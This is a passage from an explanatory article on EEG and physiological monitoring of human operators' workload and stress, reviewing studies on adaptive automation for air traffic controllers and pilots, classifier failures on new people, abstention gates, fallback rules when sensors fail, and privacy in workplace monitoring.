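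The fourth pilot's skin signal went flat near zero partway through, perhaps because the electrodes had lost contact. The team excluded that recording from the analysis. A live monitor without a contact check might have classified the pilot as unusually calm.

### No true value to compare with

Workload has no definitive test like the full ECG a cardiologist reads to check whether a watch was right about atrial fibrillation, so researchers use self-reports, task difficulty or performance instead. The usual self-report is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, effort, frustration and three other qualities. Because people complete it after the task, it relies on memory and can't trigger help during the task. Task difficulty is easy to record, but the same task may overwhelm a beginner and bore an expert. Performance can stay good for a long time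 as workload rises because people try harder.

Measures of mental workload often disagree. Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation*, trained a separate EEG model for each of 19 people to distinguish an easy memory task from a hard one. The models were right 99% of the time. The same people then answered easy, medium and hard questions about charts. They rated the medium and hard questions as more demanding than the easy ones, but the EEG estimates did not differ significantly between any of the levels.

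Yim and colleagues suggest that EEG may detect unconscious effort that people don't report. Alternatively, the models may have learned the differences between two memory tasks, or even between two stretches of recording, rather than workload in general. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because it has no third measure of workload that everyone accepts as correct.

*Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (Shama, Emmanouilidou and Tashev, 2026) used as its ground truth a score calculated from simulator flight logs, task difficulty, and each person's skill and learning rate. For people whose data the model had not seen, the best correlation between the EEG estimate and this score was about 0.3, so the estimate explained roughly 9% of the variation in the score. The weak correlation could be due to the EEG, the score or both.

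This limits how much abstention can help. A signal quality index can detect a loose electrode, but a confidence score is only as meaningful as the labels used in training. If those labels were "easy task" and "hard task", 90% confidence in "hard task" means that the operator's brain activity resembles activity recorded during the hard task, and the operator may still be coping well.

### Helping a busy air traffic controller

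In adaptive automation, a system changes how much of the work it does as the operator's state or the task changes. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested it on 12 students finishing their training as air traffic controllers in Toulouse. The students wore nine EEG electrodes while directing simulated traffic, and the system worked as follows:

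1. Before the test, record each student for three minutes in easy traffic and three minutes in hard traffic. Use these recordings to choose the brain-wave features that best separate the two, and to set a personal threshold.
2. During the test, divide the EEG into two-second stretches, starting a new one every eighth of a second.
3. Correct for blinks, and discard stretches with implausibly large or sudden changes.
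4. Combine frontal theta and parietal alpha activity (from the upper back of the head) into a workload index, averaged over 30 seconds.
5. Turn on the aids when the index is above the threshold, and turn them off when it is below.

The four on-screen aids showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking, made collision warnings more conspicuous and hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector.

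The 30-second average prevents the aids from flickering on and off, but it delays them. If the unsmoothed index jumped from 0.2 to 0.8, the 30-second average would take about 14 seconds to cross the mean threshold of 0.48. On the calibration recordings, the software distinguished easy from hard traffic 75% of the time.

Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the aids available and one without, in random order. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five, and the analysis left out the transition between them. In the results below, p is the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect:

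| Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Times the aids switched on, hard against easy traffic | More often in hard traffic | 0.04 |
| EEG index without aids, hard against easy traffic | Higher in hard traffic | 0.03 |
| EEG index with aids, hard against easy traffic | No significant difference | 0.65 |
| EEG index in hard traffic, with against without aids | Lower with aids | 0.04 |
| EEG index in easy traffic, with against without aids | No significant difference | 0.95 |
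| Reaction time, with against without aids | Faster with aids | 0.045 |
| Questionnaire, with against without aids | No significant difference | 0.068 |

The results mostly point in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. With seven comparisons, a common correction for multiple testing would require a p-value below about 0.007, and none of the p-values is close to that. The EEG index that triggered the aids also served as evidence that they worked, but hiding aircraft changes what a controller sees, which could alter alpha waves without making the work easier.

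The experiment also compared help with no help, so it can't show that the brain signal was a good trigger. The students might have done just as well with the aids on all the time, or with a rule that turned them on when the sector held more than a certain number of aircraft. A fair test would give a second group the same amount of help at times unrelated to their EEG.

The paper gives no rule for whether the aids should stay on, switch off or do something else when the signal is lost. If the software discarded every stretch for 30 seconds, it would have nothing to average.

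### When the workload estimate never changes

van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, describe a more recent test of this kind of system. Fifteen Dutch air force pilots flew a virtual-reality simulator with five levels of difficulty, from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon. After each two-minute trial, software classified the pilot's workload from EEG as low or high. The next trial was then one level harder or one level easier.

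The pilots' flight performance, self-reported workload and engagement did not differ significantly from when they followed a fixed sequence from easy to difficult.

For five of the 15 pilots, the classifier gave the same answer on every trial in both sequences. The adaptive sequence started at level 3, so constant "low" answers would move a pilot to level 5 by the third trial and keep them there, while constant "high" answers would keep them at level 1. The classifier was probably not responding to those pilots' workload, but a log would show a valid answer for every trial.

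A simple comparison of the answers in clear weather and with a false horizon could catch this. If they are the same, the software should abstain for that pilot and use the fixed sequence. Falling back would do little harm to training, since the adaptive sequence had no measurable advantage.

The classifier was trained on data from six other pilots doing different tasks. Their workload was high because they did a listening task while flying, whereas the new pilots had to cope with poor visibility. Van Weelden and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to detect listening, or doing two tasks at once, instead of overall workload. They recommend a short calibration for each pilot.

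Asking the pilots to rate their own workload might have worked better. Their ratings after each trial rose with their flying errors, with a correlation of 0.56 in the fixed sequence and 0.30 in the adaptive one. An instructor can easily ask for a rating between trials, but a controller in heavy traffic has no time to give one.

### New people, new days and real aircraft

The best recent models also lose much of their accuracy on people they have not seen before. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGIB-Workload*, tested a model on three collections of EEG recordings. It was more accurate than the 12 existing methods they compared it with, both on familiar people and on new ones:

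| Recordings | People | Same person | New person | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or multitasking | 48 | 96.1% | 80.8% | 50% |
| Rest or mental arithmetic | 36 | 87.5% | 74.9% | 50% |
| Five workload levels in air traffic control | 8 | 81.9% | 29.3% | 20% |

The last row is closest to a real job, and for a new controller the model was only slightly better than guessing. Training on more than seven other controllers would probably help. But Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that patterns of connection between brain regions are often more alike in one person doing different tasks than in different people doing the same task. A model can therefore learn to recognise the person instead of the workload.

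Published accuracy figures can also be too high. Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, report 74.75% accuracy at distinguishing easy from hard tasks in people the model had not been trained on. They trained the model for 190 rounds, checked it on the test person and reported the highest accuracy from any round. Random guesses on that person's 72 samples, made afresh in each round, would produce a best score of about 66% on average. Successive training rounds are similar, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but nobody could choose the best round in advance for a new operator.

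Calibrating a monitor for each person solves only part of the problem, because signals also change from day to day. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) covers a related task, detecting from EEG when a car passenger perceives danger. Every model did worse on recordings from a different day. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) ranged from 54% to 77%, where guessing would give 50%.

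People also improve with practice. In the simulator study by Shama and colleagues, the average workload score fell from 0.90 to 0.64 over five days. A monitor may need recalibrating for an operator even if the sensor and the brain signals are stable, because the "hard" task used to set the threshold is no longer hard.

Results from real aircraft are more encouraging, at least for signal quality. McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, recorded nine commercial pilots who did tasks on a tablet while another pilot flew the plane. Software detected their mistakes from EEG with 87.8% accuracy in flight and 89.2% in the laboratory. Accuracy was only about two percentage points lower in tight spirals at twice normal gravity than in level flight. For pilots whose data were not used to train the software, accuracy in flight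 was still 86.8%.

The other sensors were less accurate. Heart signals were almost useless, at 51.5%. Eye tracking reached 82.5%, but the team could collect it from only four of the nine pilots because the others needed prescription glasses. EEG accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% between individuals.

Detecting mistakes is a different task from estimating workload. The test also used equal numbers of one-second windows with and without mistakes. The published figures imply that the software wrongly flagged about 12% of the windows without mistakes. If a pilot made a mistake in one second out of every 100, the software would raise about seven false alerts a minute, and only 7% of its alerts would be correct. A cockpit system would have to combine many windows before acting.

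### A stress monitor that failed one person

Farahani and colleagues' stress classifier, described at the start, averaged 93% accuracy but missed every stress window of one person, Subject 14. Each person had only about 74 non-stress windows and 21 stress windows, so even a program that never reported stress would be right 78% of the time.

The study's second dataset shows this even more clearly. Average accuracy across 35 people was 73.9%, about the same as for a program that never reported stress, and the classifier detected only 12.9% of the stress windows.

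To catch such failures, Farahani and colleagues built the Individual Conformal Coupling Monitor (ICCM), the gate that checks whether a person's signals relate to each other as usual. For the first dataset, it works as follows:

1. Record the person when they are known not to be stressed. Divide the recording into 60-second windows, each starting 30 seconds after the last.
2. In each window, measure how closely skin conductance, heart rate and skin temperature follow each other. Each of the three pairs gives two numbers, one for changes at the same moment and one that allows a delay of up to ten seconds.
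3. Average these six numbers over all the windows to get a personal baseline, and calculate how far each window is from it.
4. For each new window, calculate its distance from the baseline and then a score, p = (1 + n) / (K + 1). K is the number of calibration windows, and n is how many of them are at least as far from the baseline as the new one.
5. If p is at least 0.05, let the classifier answer. If it is between 0.025 and 0.05, wait for the next window. If it is lower, abstain.

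With 74 calibration windows, the gate abstains only if the new window is further from the baseline than all of them. It waits if one or two are at least as far away, and otherwise the classifier gives a result. The gate needs at least 40 calibration windows, or about 20 minutes of continuous recording, before it can abstain. Somebody also has to confirm that the person was calm throughout.

In the 18 stress windows from Subject 14 that passed the gate, the links between the signals were close enough to the subject's non-stress pattern. The gate checks whether a window is usual for that person, but the classifier learned to recognize stress from other people's data, so it could still misclassify windows that passed.

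Even for the group as a whole, the gate added little. In the first dataset it withheld about 46 windows, but the classifier would have got only eight of them wrong. Farahani and colleagues also compared the gate with withholding the same number of answers at random, or withholding those in which the classifier had the least confidence:

| Method | False alerts, first dataset | False alerts, second dataset |
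|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 29 | 94 |
| ICCM | 27 | 92 |
| Random abstention | 29 | 87 |
| Abstention on low confidence | 25 | 71 |

Abstaining when confidence was low removed more false alerts than the gate in both datasets, and in the second, even random abstention outperformed the gate. The comparison covers only false alerts, so it does not show which method would prevent more missed stress. Withholding low-confidence answers can still leave misses made with high confidence, as the intensive-care tests described earlier showed.

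The study's main evidence for the gate comes from the first dataset, where the classifier was less accurate for people with more unusual links (a correlation of −0.61). Without Subject 14, the correlation becomes +0.19, which is not significant. The correlation in the second dataset is −0.41, but the team chose different settings for that dataset after seeing how each version performed. Neither version worked on the other dataset.

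Testing the classifier on each person before relying on it would protect someone like Subject 14 more directly. The classifier detected about 77% of stress windows overall. If it worked that well for a new wearer and its errors were independent, it would have only about a 1% chance of missing three short, deliberately stressful tasks in a row. Missing all three would therefore suggest that the classifier fails completely for that person. The monitor should then stay off, because abstaining on a few unusual windows would not correct such a failure.

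### When the sensor fails while the operator needs help

An overloaded controller who loses an automated aid has to take back a task that was already too much for them, whereas an attentive driver can manage the driving when a camera failure ends assisted driving.

The sensor may also be more likely to fail during overload. Talking and moving disturb EEG, and controllers probably do more of both in heavy traffic. Suppose a controller is overloaded 20% of the time, and the signal is unusable in 10% of overloaded minutes and 4% of the others. When the signal is lost, the chance that the controller is overloaded would then be about 38%, up from 20%. Researchers could use Aricò and colleagues' method to find the real figures, by comparing how much EEG the software discards in easy and hard traffic.

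Consider a controller who can handle ten requests a minute when 14 are arriving. Software handles five of them, leaving nine. The workload signal then fails, the peak lasts another five minutes, and traffic drops to eight requests a minute. The table compares four rules for what to do with the help:

| Rule after the signal fails | Requests per minute for the controller during the peak | Backlog when the peak ends | New requests per minute afterwards |
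|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw all help immediately | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Return one request per minute, every minute | 10, rising to 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Keep the last level of help | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep it until traffic falls, then return the tasks | 9 | 0 | 8 |

Returning tasks gradually only halves the backlog here, because the tasks come back while the controller is still busy. It works better when the pace depends on traffic rather than on time.

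Keeping the last level of help avoids a backlog, but if this continues for too long, with only three requests a minute, the controller may lose track of what the software is doing. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that people with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve aircraft conflicts that the software had missed.

If the help was off when the signal failed, keeping the last state could leave the controller without help through the next peak in workload. The system then needs a way to detect overload without body signals, much as an insulin pump switches to a fixed rate when it loses its glucose readings. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* shows that changes in workload can be predicted from recent events and the operator's own actions, in a simulation of managing a fleet of drones.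 For a controller, the number of aircraft and unanswered radio calls might be enough.

The right response to a poor reading can also depend on its cause. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted driving, describes how a system can take over when a person is overloaded, or hand work back to an inattentive person to get them involved again. Similarly, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, suggest gradually removing automation as a person's awareness of what is happening declines, but having the system take over tasks if awareness becomes critically low.

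Smith and colleagues want continuous estimates of awareness so that a system can adjust how much help it gives in small steps. They recorded 31 people with six kinds of sensor and regularly paused a flight simulation to ask them what was happening. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than using the average, their models scored 0.36 for awareness overall and 0 for how well people understood the situation. These results may be enough to justify adjusting a display, but they are weak evidence for giving or taking away control. If the sensors fail completely, the system has no estimate of awareness, and it should not treat the missing estimate as a reason to change the amount of help.

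Another option is to let the operator choose the level of automation. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment by Calhoun and colleagues in which pilots of unmanned aircraft could switch between four levels during a mission. The results were promising, and the pilots wanted more flexibility. But choosing takes attention, which an overloaded operator lacks, so the system needs a safe default. The screen could show "Workload signal lost. Help stays on" and let the operator take tasks back one at a time. If the operator did nothing, the help would continue until traffic fell.

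Different aids may also need different rules. In the Toulouse system, highlighting the aircraft whose pilot is speaking does little harm, so it could stay on indefinitely. Hiding aircraft and less urgent alerts removes information that the controller might later need. The hidden items should return once traffic is light enough, but not all at once during a peak.

Researchers could compare these rules in a simulator. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes software in which automation can either take over a task without the operator's consent or wait for the operator to hand it over. Experimenters could disconnect the workload signal at the busiest moment, apply a different rule to each group and count the errors over the next few minutes.

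### Introducing monitors in stages

*Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting tests far from real operations. Volunteers would first wear the sensors while playing a simple computer game. Later tests would use a trainer that reproduces the core of the job, then a full simulator, and finally the workplace. Developers can discard uncomfortable or redundant sensors while mistakes do little harm, so professionals receive a more practical device.

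The plan is sensible, but success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. The Dutch classifier stopped being useful when both the pilots and the source of their workload changed, even though the flights were still simulated. Each stage therefore needs a new accuracy test for each person and a rule for when to stop. Grzeszczuk and colleagues set no minimum accuracy for moving to the next stage. It would also make sense to disconnect the sensor deliberately in the full simulator before anyone relies on it at work.

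### What an employer should be able to see

Grzeszczuk and colleagues warn that operators may fear that an employer will use constant monitoring to judge and remove them. This fear affects data quality as well as privacy. A controller who expects a high workload score to count against them may loosen the sensor before a busy shift. The resulting gap in the signal would partly reflect distrust, so the system should not treat it as evidence of overload.

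A safety log needs surprisingly little information about the person's mind. It should record:

- when the signal was lost and returned, and the cause if known
- which aids were on, and whether the software or the operator changed them
- how much traffic there was
- what the screen told the operator
- whether the monitor had passed its most recent test for that person.

These items would let an investigator work out whether the system withdrew help at a bad moment. The workload scores are much less reliable, since heat or physical effort can raise them and the classifier may not work at all for a particular operator, so they are a poor basis for an appraisal. It would be reasonable to delete the scores after a short period unless there is an incident, and to give managers only team totals.

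Somebody still has to check each person's results, because team averages would hide a person like Subject 14. The operator and a technician outside the management line could do this. Removing names from the raw EEG may not protect people, since the patterns of connection in it can be distinctive to one person. The safest course is not to keep the raw signal after calibration unless the operator agrees.

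Consent also has to leave the operator with a real alternative. Someone who declines to wear the sensor should still get help triggered by traffic. The system needs this trigger anyway for when the signal fails.
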